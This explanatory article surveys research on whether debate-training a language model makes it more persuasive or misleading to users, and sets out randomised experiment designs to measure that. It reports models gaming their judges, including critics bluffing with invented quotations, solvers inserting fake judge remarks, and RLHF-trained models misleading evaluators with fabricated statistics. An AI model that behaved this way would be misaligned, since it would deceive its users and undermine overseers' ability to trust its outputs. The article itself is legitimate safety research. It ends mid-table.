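# How to test whether debate training makes an AI assistant more persuasive or misleading to its users

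## What is debate training, and why might it change how an assistant treats users?

Debate training is a way to train language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model argues for an answer, another (often a copy) argues back, and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and its verdict determines the reward from which the debaters learn. Researchers developed the method for questions that a supervisor cannot easily check alone, reasoning that people can often recognise a flaw once someone points it out.

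Developers may later deploy a model trained to argue this way as an ordinary assistant. In assistant chat, a person asks for information, advice or help, and no opposing model replies. If the debate training changes how the model affects that person, the change is called transfer. No published experiment on people appears to have tested for transfer directly, and there are serious reasons to expect that it could either help or harm users.

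### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its simplest version, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins and which loses, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

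"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge swings back. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Bob wins, training makes the model more likely to produce speeches like Bob's and less likely to produce speeches like Alice's.

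Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later changed the rules in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by assigning the answers, one right and one wrong, to two copies of a model. The questions were about a short story that the debaters could read, while the judge, also a language model, saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater spoke twice, and its reward was the judge's final confidence in its answer. Since both debaters were the same model, half of its practice went into defending wrong answers. Irving and colleagues had hoped to avoid this by letting the agents choose what to argue for, even if both gave the same answer.

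Another version has a solver and a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model solved a mathematics problem and another copy criticised the solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25, before any penalties for length or format.

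Without Alice, Bob praises Bali, nobody mentions the passport, and the judge decides whether to believe him. This is called consultancy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised it as a comparison for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their lone expert had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model may learn only to sound truthful. Arnesen and colleagues turned consultancy into a training method, consultancy training, which rewards a model for convincing a judge with no opponent present.

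### Why honesty might win

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a story consistent with everything the opponent might raise, while the opponent, a copy of the same model and so about as capable, needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, lying loses debates, and training pushes both sides towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

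They acknowledged that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. It holds only if the opponent notices the flaw and the judge understands the objection. They also worried that people might cling to their existing beliefs, and they gave one passage the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They answered, in part, that other kinds of reinforcement learning can also teach a model to fool whatever scores it.

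### From judge to user

The 2018 claim is about judges. Irving and colleagues expected that after training, the system would only need to state its answer, without a debate. A user who reads that answer, unlike a judge, doesn't see an opponent challenge it.

A debate judge knows that each speaker wants to win and can discount the speeches accordingly. A user expects help from an assistant and may not discount its answers at all, so a confident phrase that barely moved the judge could move the user a good deal. But the user hasn't told the model to win anything, and habits of advocacy may have little effect when the model has no side to defend. Users do tend to reveal their opinions as they chat, though, and the model might adopt those opinions as its side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, described a judge's character to four models and asked which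 side of a contested question, often a moral one, each would rather defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had consistently given when asked beforehand. They were preparing to persuade, however, and the experiment involved no debate training, so it doesn't show whether such training would strengthen this tendency or leave it unchanged.

The missing rebuttal may matter more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. After a debate between two copies of the model, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a session with a single consultant, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no detectable change. An assistant's user is closer to the second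 situation, so they can miss a trick that an opponent would have exposed. Debate training may still help the user if it has taught the model to drop claims that don't survive a rebuttal. How much it helps depends on what the opponent could refute to the judge's satisfaction during training, and some unfair arguments are hard to refute. The model's own skill at rebuttal may go unused in a chat, where it has no opponent.

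Debate judges are also given the task of evaluating arguments. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study earned a score based on the probability they gave to the correct answer, and they learned the truth after every debate. Many users never find out whether the assistant was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment with models as judges. A critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. Some judges merely summarised the objections, and for them the critic made no difference. Advocacy without a critic made judges more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. If people behave similarly, an assistant can easily bluff a user who doesn't check its claims. But a user who reads only the first line of a response never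 sees the argument, so almost all that matters for that user is whether the answer is accurate.

### What could carry over

The pessimistic expectation is that debate training will teach a model to persuade regardless of truth, because it rewards the model for winning the verdict. A model that is assigned an answer at random defends the correct one only half the time, but a technique that works for either answer is useful in every debate.

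Arguments that exploit cognitive biases can sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models write 68 debates about detective stories, 64 of them with one side rewritten to exploit a known bias. The rewritten side might focus the reader on an early piece of information, slip in a logical fallacy, use jargon or go on for longer. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.9 to 14.2 points. The 8.6-point figure combines debates in which the rewritten side accused the real culprit with debates in which it accused an innocent suspect.

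The result is less damning than it sounds, because the rebuttals participants read were written without knowledge of the trick. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged. In debate training, the opponent would have a strong incentive to expose the trick if it could recognise it. Still, Kenton and colleagues, who did train debaters, think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, for instance with word limits.

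Optimists expect debate training to discourage baseless claims that would pass in consultancy, because an opponent gains by exposing them. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim can hurt a debater even without a rebuttal, because it looks weak beside a well-supported one. In their experiments, debaters quoted the story more as training went on, while consultants quoted it less. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) goes further and treats effective persuasion as inseparable from producing and evaluating reasons. That seems too strong, since jargon and sheer length can also sway people.

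A weaker premise is enough for the optimist. A model trained to look for flaws in answers, including its own, may give users better answers and reasons they can check. It may also admit ignorance more readily if judges reward justified admissions of ignorance, as Irving and colleagues recommended. Such a model could well be more persuasive than one without debate training and also leave its users better informed. The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues offer mixed support. Models persuaded a model judge more often when they defended the position they had given beforehand, but another model rated their arguments against that position as higher in quality.

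Debate training might also have no effect on ordinary conversations. Kenton and colleagues use a single network as both solver and critic, with the prompt determining its role. A model that can keep those roles separate may also keep both out of ordinary conversations. Including ordinary instruction-following examples in the training mix could help maintain this separation. Arnesen and colleagues included one such example for every two debate or consultancy samples in the first stage of training, to preserve the model's general abilities. Debate skills might then appear only in response to debate prompts, or when a user asks the assistant to argue a case.

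### Persuasion, manipulation and misleading effect

Persuasion here means any influence through communication that changes a person's belief or behaviour. This is close to the definition in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It includes what they call rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example through false claims, guilt or false urgency. An assistant that invents a shortage of flights to Bali to hurry a booking is manipulating the user. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in the process even if the attempt fails, and they treat harmful outcomes separately.

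A misleading effect is a shift in the user's belief away from the truth, whatever technique caused it. For example, an assistant might describe Bali's beaches accurately and without pressure but never mention passports. A user without a passport may then become more confident that they can take the trip. Using guilt to push someone towards a correct belief is a form of pressure, but it doesn't have a misleading effect.

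Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a theoretical reason to distinguish truthful statements from truthful impressions. A debater can win with the correct answer and still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They write the debater's aim as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success at the task, Ψ is some further effect of the exchange and λ is the weight the debater gives to that effect. In their formal model, small slants need not make the debater lose, and the information these slants convey can build up over the rounds. A correct verdict therefore cannot rule out slanted answers, although the model does not predict that debate training will produce them, because the ordinary debate reward contains no Ψ.

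### What a randomised experiment measures

People who choose one assistant over another differ in many ways, and those differences could explain why their beliefs differ afterwards. A randomised experiment addresses this by assigning each person an assistant at random.

Imagine that 1,000 people ask an assistant the same factual question. Half of them, chosen at random, talk to a debate-trained model. The other half, the control group, talk to a matched control model, which had the same starting point, data, amount of training and chat tuning but no debate reward. Afterwards, everyone rates how likely they think the correct answer is to be true, from 0 to 100.

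For each person *i* there are two possible results: *Y*ᵢ(1) after talking to the debate-trained model and *Y*ᵢ(0) after talking to the control model. The effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe it, because each person has only one of the two conversations. The average treatment effect is the average of these differences over everyone:

ATE = average of [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)]

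Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, prior knowledge, gullibility and everything else, so the difference between the group averages is a fair estimate of this quantity, subject to chance variation. If the debate-trained group averages 58 and the control group 63, the estimate is −5, meaning that debate training left users five points further from the truth on average. An average can hide large differences between users. The same −5 would result if the debate-trained model helped half the users by 10 points and set the other half back by 20.

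The control group determines what an experiment measures. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants, in which some people chatted with Gemini 3 Pro while it pursued a hidden goal and the control group read static information cards that also favoured one side. This comparison measures how much more a chat with a model steered in this way influences people than slanted cards do. It would reveal little about debate training, because an assistant might be more persuasive than the cards with or without that training. To test debate training, the control group needs to talk to an otherwise identical assistant trained without the debate reward.

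## What have experiments on trained models already shown?

That comparison is still missing, but several teams have trained models to persuade a judge and then examined what the models learned. In the main debate experiments, the judge was another model. The closest experiment involving people used human approval to train the models, without any debate, and critics have found serious faults in its training setup.

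### Better verdicts and better answers

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, in two stages. The model first learned to imitate debate transcripts, some by people and some by GPT-4. It then debated itself. At each turn for the side being trained, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training made the model more likely to produce speeches like the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. Each of two rounds added 7,512 pairs of speeches.

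The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo finetuned on the verdicts of human judges. Without that finetuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was defending the wrong answer in half the cases.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate transcripts. On 433 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher when two copies of the fully trained debater argued than when two copies of the imitation-only version did, even though training did not reward accurate verdicts. Consultancy training also made the model more convincing, raising the share of the time the judge sided with it from 36% to about half, but the judge's verdicts did not become more accurate. An earlier attempt to train debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, produced no significant gain in accuracy. Khan and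 colleagues found a significant gain in 2024, but they optimised the arguments during the debate and did not train the debaters.

Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge both sides. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant. Combining its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised that to 72%, and showing it both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75%. Debate, in which the speakers could answer each other, reached 77%. The judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, which gave the speakers no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates.

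The gain may not reach users, because seven of the nine points between a lone consultant and a debate came from access to the other side's case.

The debater's habit of citing evidence could carry over to its answers to users. The finished debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the imitator's. Consultants instead quoted 70% less, though that figure is very noisy. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of what it quoted had already appeared in its first.

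A debater that quotes more is not always more honest. In one sample transcript, two debaters argue about why a family is making a journey. The first, assigned to argue that they are missionaries, quotes a relative looking forward to having as many babies as they want, and calls this a hallmark of missionary colonisation. The second, assigned to argue that they are out to make money, quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he once made and treats this as proof of the family's motive. The fully trained model produced both speeches, and one of them defends a wrong answer. A reader who doesn't know the story would struggle to tell which debater was reading too much into the text.

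Whether the answers improve matters more to a user who skips the argument and takes the answer. Kenton and colleagues measured this on competition-style mathematics problems, with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as solver and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In some runs, the solver faced the judge alone and soon learned reward hacking, earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. Its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

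They tracked the judge's decline with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions and also 90% of wrong ones, no matter how many of its verdicts are correct. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but with one, both the coefficient and the solver's accuracy held up for much longer.

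At its best, the solver that trained with a critic got 74.7% of new problems right, against 72.6% for the solver that trained without one. A solver whose reward came straight from the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The improvement is small, and Kenton and colleagues concede that their statistics overstate its certainty, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

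When trained with only a judge, the solver also began to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. A solver trained with a critic didn't develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. So an opponent can keep at least one kind of deception from becoming common. The experiment used a single judge and only math problems, not ordinary questions from people.

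### What the critic learned

The same training made the critic less likely to confirm correct solutions. Its default prompt called it an honest broker with a duty to confirm them, and early on it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it lost points for doing so and the reward outweighed the prompt. Some of its objections were fair, such as pointing out a step that the solver had skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes.

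In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the judge was easy to sway. Giving the solver a chance to reply improved both the verdicts and the solver's accuracy, but it also taught the solver to write in capitals and accuse its critic. The judging improved while the solver's conduct got worse, which is a good reason not to treat a judge's accuracy as a measure of how a debater will behave towards people.

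These critics all worked under limits of 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that in preliminary runs without a limit, the critic fooled the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed. They also discuss a concurrent experiment with a Qwen model, which had nearly mastered its easier mathematics problems before training began. That critic also learned to exploit the judge, by raising spurious objections, but the solver's answers still improved.

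Kenton and colleagues don't consider a lying critic a failure. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. At deployment, they would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This is reasonable if the goal is an accurate reward, but discarding the critic's speeches doesn't undo what the shared network learned from producing them. The assistant could still bluff when a user questions its answer, and the mathematics results can't show whether it would.

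Another experiment suggests that arguing well and informing well are different skills. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the answer key to train critics for two tasks. A critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. A critic trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved much more slowly, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

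Training led the solver to answer honestly when that was the easier way to win. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first and sometimes accidentally revealed the instruction to the judge. With training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem, with or without a critic. Training did not correct a critic told to mislead the weakened judge, which continued to believe the arithmetic errors the critic invented.

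### Would it work on another audience?

A trick that an assistant learns against its training judge can hurt users only if it also works on other audiences. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with a second judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. They compared the win rates of model versions from different points in training under the two judges. Among debaters the correlation was 0.98, so the versions that did best with one judge also did best with the other. Among consultants it was only 0.51.

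These results suggest that debaters learn generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learn the quirks of one judge. That is encouraging for debate as a method of supervision, but the implications for users are less clear. A consultant's tricks may not work on a person, but a debater's skill seems to transfer to other judges, and it can be used to defend wrong answers as well as right ones. The correlation would be just as high if every winning answer were false. GPT-4o also belongs to the same family of models as the training judge, so a person would be a much harder test of whether the skill transfers.

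Kenton and colleagues found another sign that persuasive habits can spread. When they repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them. They reason that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on every question, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem.

People may also have similar weaknesses across subjects, such as a liking for confident detail. If so, a habit that a model learned in mathematics could appear in its travel advice. This is conjecture, because the new problems were still mathematics problems and the judge was the same.

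Model judges are also not a dependable guide to what convinces people. In the 2026 comparison by Carro and colleagues, people corrected their judgments after reading debates, but weaker models did not. A critic that writes in capitals may sway a weakened Flash Lite and put a human reader off. But a critic trained against people might learn subtler methods that these experiments would not have revealed.

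The audience's ability matters even when the audience is a model. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that debate improves on consultancy when the judge is above a certain level of capability. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was above that level when it judged debates by Opus 4.6, and the benefit appeared in code, logic and mathematics. The debaters had no debate training, so the result is about which judges benefit from hearing a debate.

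### What people accepted after approval training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested trained models on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answers. Its reward came from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one. They also trained a programming model, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, people who checked programs had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

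For the reading questions, the researchers recruited 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each had three minutes per question, could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after this training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
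|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it did change how the wrong answers were argued. The original model tended to contradict itself or cite something irrelevant, while the trained model stayed consistent. For one question, about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations that put the benefit to the US economy at $16 billion a year. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

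The reward seems to have been responsible. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correctness, using the answer key or the full set of tests, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less. On the reading questions, their explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure".

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that training had cut the reading passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough text to settle the question. The reward models scored a question, two possible answers and an argument without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check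 it. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment that used the general reward model, this time with the newer Llama 3.1, complete passages and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and prompt, accuracy stayed near chance, but the hacking didn't return. The choice of model or prompt must therefore matter too, although they blame the original hacking entirely on the missing text.

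The rerun involved no human evaluators, and it left out the reward model behind the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although that reward model had the same blind spot. The programming results have a milder version of the problem. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

The human data still show that people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from these models after training. The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary approval training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how often standard training leads models to do so.

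Their findings also point to a problem for debate training. When neither the model nor the judge can work out the right answer, an equally ignorant opponent can't expose much. Arnesen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting both debaters read the full story.

Evaluators are also a poor substitute for users. Their job was to check an answer. Wen and colleagues had also dropped ten of their first 45 recruits for the reading task because of low accuracy, which in many cases came from agreeing blindly with the model. An assistant's users include people who would have failed that screening. The evaluators gave their verdicts only after reading the argument, so the results show how many wrong answers they accepted but not how much any argument changed their beliefs.

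Kenton and colleagues say future work should connect debate training to behaviours including persuasion, deception and sycophancy. Researchers still need to test debate-trained models on ordinary users in assistant chat to learn whether the effects of debate training transfer to that setting.

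## What result would count as transfer?

A test of transfer needs to compare a debate-trained model with its matched control under each of two prompts, with different participants talking to each model. Uninstructed persuasion is how far a model changes participants' views when the prompt only asks it to help the user. Instructed persuasion is how far it changes their views when the prompt tells it to argue for a position.

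Let *Ȳ* be the average outcome in a group, such as the number of points by which people's beliefs moved in a chosen direction. The effect of debate training without an instruction to persuade is

*T*₀ = *Ȳ*(debate-trained, uninstructed) − *Ȳ*(control, uninstructed)

and its effect with such an instruction is

*T*₁ = *Ȳ*(debate-trained, instructed) − *Ȳ*(control, instructed).

If *T*₀ differs from zero, debate training has changed how the model affects people who only wanted help. *T*₁ measures an ability that someone would have to ask the model to use. The difference, *T*₁ − *T*₀, is how much more the training matters when someone asks the model to persuade.

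Subtracting the control matters because assistants influence people even without debate training. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 people in the United States chat with one of six widely used models, most of them about policy proposals. The models had no instructions to persuade, but about 44% of those who discussed policy said the chat had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. The six models came from different developers but had very similar effects, so *T*₀ could easily be small.

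A test for transfer has to measure a change in people. Counting persuasive techniques in the assistant's replies is not enough. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for 40 such techniques in simulated chats and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from models with no instruction to persuade. The most common was an appeal to logic, which a helpful answer can hardly avoid. Debate training could hardly raise a share that is already so close to 100%. Counting only worse techniques is not a safe substitute for measuring changes in people. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. But they did not detect a difference in how often the two versions changed people's beliefs about policy. Both versions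 had a goal to pursue, so both count as instructed here.

### Ability without use

A model can learn to persuade and still not do it unasked, because training can tie a behaviour to the prompt used with it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though often still in capitals. They explain that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Similarly, a prompt that tells a debater to win might keep its advocacy confined to debates.

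However, the prompt has to describe the behaviour. Similar-looking prompts that left it out did not work. Kenton and colleagues tried both the honest-broker prompt and one that told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution. If the same mechanism is at work, one-sided criticism should spread more after training with the honest-broker prompt than with the other, because its instructions are quite different from the behaviour that was rewarded. This is a guess, since Tan and colleagues trained models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning.

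Persuasion can also spread when the training examples look like ordinary chat. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on persuasive arguments about harmless topics, presenting each claim as a user's message and the argument as the reply. They excluded deceptive arguments. After training, the model tried to talk simulated users into conspiracy theories 59% of the time without being told to persuade, up from 23% before. The study measured only attempts to persuade, not changes in anyone's beliefs, but the result is a good reason to measure *T*₀ directly rather than infer it from *T*₁.

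Wen and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting intended and unintended deception. A detector based on a model's internal activity almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead people through approval training.

*T*₁ also depends on the wording of the instruction. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, but 40.7% did when it was also instructed to hide that aim. The debate-trained model and its control therefore need identical instructions, and the result may not hold for other instructions.

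### The direction problem

If a prompt tells a model to argue for a proposal and the user's support for it rises from 40 to 52, the model has moved the user 12 points towards its target. An assistant asked only to help has no such target, so a researcher cannot say whether the same 12-point rise is a success.

Chang and colleagues adapted a test in which a model is told to argue for a particular claim. They removed the instruction but still counted only arguments for the claim. On controversial topics, the rate of such arguments barely changed after training, from 78% to 77%. But the trained model often took a firm stand for or against a claim where the original model had given both sides, and the count missed every argument against.

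One answer is to measure how far participants move towards the model's own view. Researchers need to record that view beforehand, by asking each model the question many times in fresh conversations that reveal nothing about the user, and taking its most frequent answer. They should exclude questions that a model doesn't answer consistently. If they instead took the view from the participant's own conversation, a participant who had talked the assistant into agreeing would look like someone the assistant had persuaded.

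Recording each model's view carefully is not enough if the two models disagree. Suppose the question is whether a town should close its centre to cars. The debate-trained model favours closing it, the control opposes it, and each moves users 4 points towards its own view. If we measure support for closing the centre, the effect of debate training is 4 − (−4) = 8 points, all of it due to the difference of opinion. If we measure movement towards each model's own view, the effect is 4 − 4 = 0. This second measure can also mislead, because one side may be easier to argue. If closing the centre is easier to argue for, the debate-trained model could move users 4 points despite being the weaker persuader.

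Measuring only how far people move, regardless of direction, creates other problems. Some of that distance is noise, because people who answer a question twice rarely give the same number. Distance also doesn't distinguish a correction from a deception. It would, however, detect an assistant that pushes users further towards what they already believed, which an average that includes direction can miss completely. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions were slightly more spread out after the chats, and suggest flattery as a possible reason. The increase was not clearly larger than among people who had chatted about travel instead.

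### Ways to fix the direction

Researchers can restrict the comparison to questions on which both models give the same answer, much as Wen and colleagues did for wrong answers. They can then measure how far each model persuades users of that answer, without having told either model to argue for it. But this discards every question on which debate training changed the answer. If the training corrected many of the model's mistakes, the comparison would leave out its main benefit.

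Assigning each model an answer to argue for lets the test use every question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) prompted a model to persuade the user of a given answer whether or not it was correct, never to switch sides, and to lie if that helped. If the answers are assigned at random, both models argue for the same answers equally often. But this only measures how persuasive the models are when instructed to persuade. Permission to lie may also hide a difference worth finding, such as a debate-trained model being less willing to make things up.

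Users' accuracy is the best main outcome for factual chats in which neither model is given a goal, because it can be used to measure whether each model moves users toward or away from the truth. Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model has become more persuasive, though, because its answers may be right more often. Comparing users' accuracy on questions that both models answer the same way can help separate the two explanations.

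Contested questions have no agreed correct answers to score a model against. Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in their participants' opinions with changes in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the issues with one another. The two sets of changes tended to go in the same direction. Researchers can use the poll results to judge which way opinions should move without relying on either model's opinion, but agreement with a poll is a weaker standard than truth. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model could sometimes inform people better than the poll did, and it would then score badly.

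### A worked example

Suppose researchers choose questions on which both models gave the same answer beforehand. They assign that answer in the instructed chats, so all four groups have the same target. The hypothetical figures below are average movements towards that answer, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Debate-trained model | Matched control | Effect of debate training |
|---|---|---|---|
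| Uninstructed | 5 | 4 | *T*₀ = 1 |
| Instructed | 12 | 9 | *T*₁ = 3 |
| Effect of the instruction | 7 | 5 | *T*₁ − *T*₀ = 2 |

Debate training adds 1 point when the model is only helping and 3 points when it is instructed to persuade. The figures for the model instructed to persuade are realistic for political topics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found an average effect of 9.4 points for models given such instructions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a control condition did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

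Debate training raised persuasion by similar proportions, 25% without the instruction and 33% with it. Measured in points, the gains differ by the 2 in the corner, which could suggest that the model mostly uses its new skill when asked. The researchers should therefore decide before the study whether to compare points or percentages. Points are usually better because they measure how far users moved.

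The estimates are also uncertain. If the 95% confidence interval for *T*₀ ran from −0.5 to 2.5, the study would neither have shown transfer nor ruled it out. If the interval for *T*₁ excluded zero and the interval for *T*₀ did not, that would not prove that the two differ. Showing a difference requires an interval for *T*₁ − *T*₀, which is usually wider than either of the others.

### What each result would mean

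More persuasion is not bad for users in itself. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, moves users *g* points towards the truth when it is right, and moves them *h* points away when it is wrong. The average movement towards the truth is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

Suppose the control model is right 70% of the time and moves users 10 points toward its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Users then gain an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. If a debate-trained model is right 80% of the time and moves users 15 points toward its answer, they gain more, at 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9 points. But suppose debate training leaves accuracy at 70% and mainly makes wrong answers more convincing, so that the model moves users 12 points when it is right (*g*) and 20 points when it is wrong (*h*). Users then gain only 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 20 = 2.4 points, even though the model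 is more persuasive in both cases.

Existing experiments make both kinds of result plausible. In Wen and colleagues' study, approval training raised the share of reading answers that people accepted by 6.0 percentage points with one reward model and 9.4 with the other, while the answers hardly became more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. Among open models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without a detectable gain in persuasion. Neither study used debate training, and only Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade.

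The table below compares possible results with the pessimistic expectation (persuasion regardless of truth) and the optimistic one (better answers and better use of evidence). Uninstructed persuasion covers questions on which both models give the same answer, while user accuracy covers all the factual questions in uninstructed chats. Concluding "no change" requires enough participants and training runs to rule out an effect large enough to matter. If users become more accurate on average, researchers still need to check discernment, meaning how well users accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, because average accuracy can rise even when wrong answers have become harder to resist.

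| Result | Reading | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
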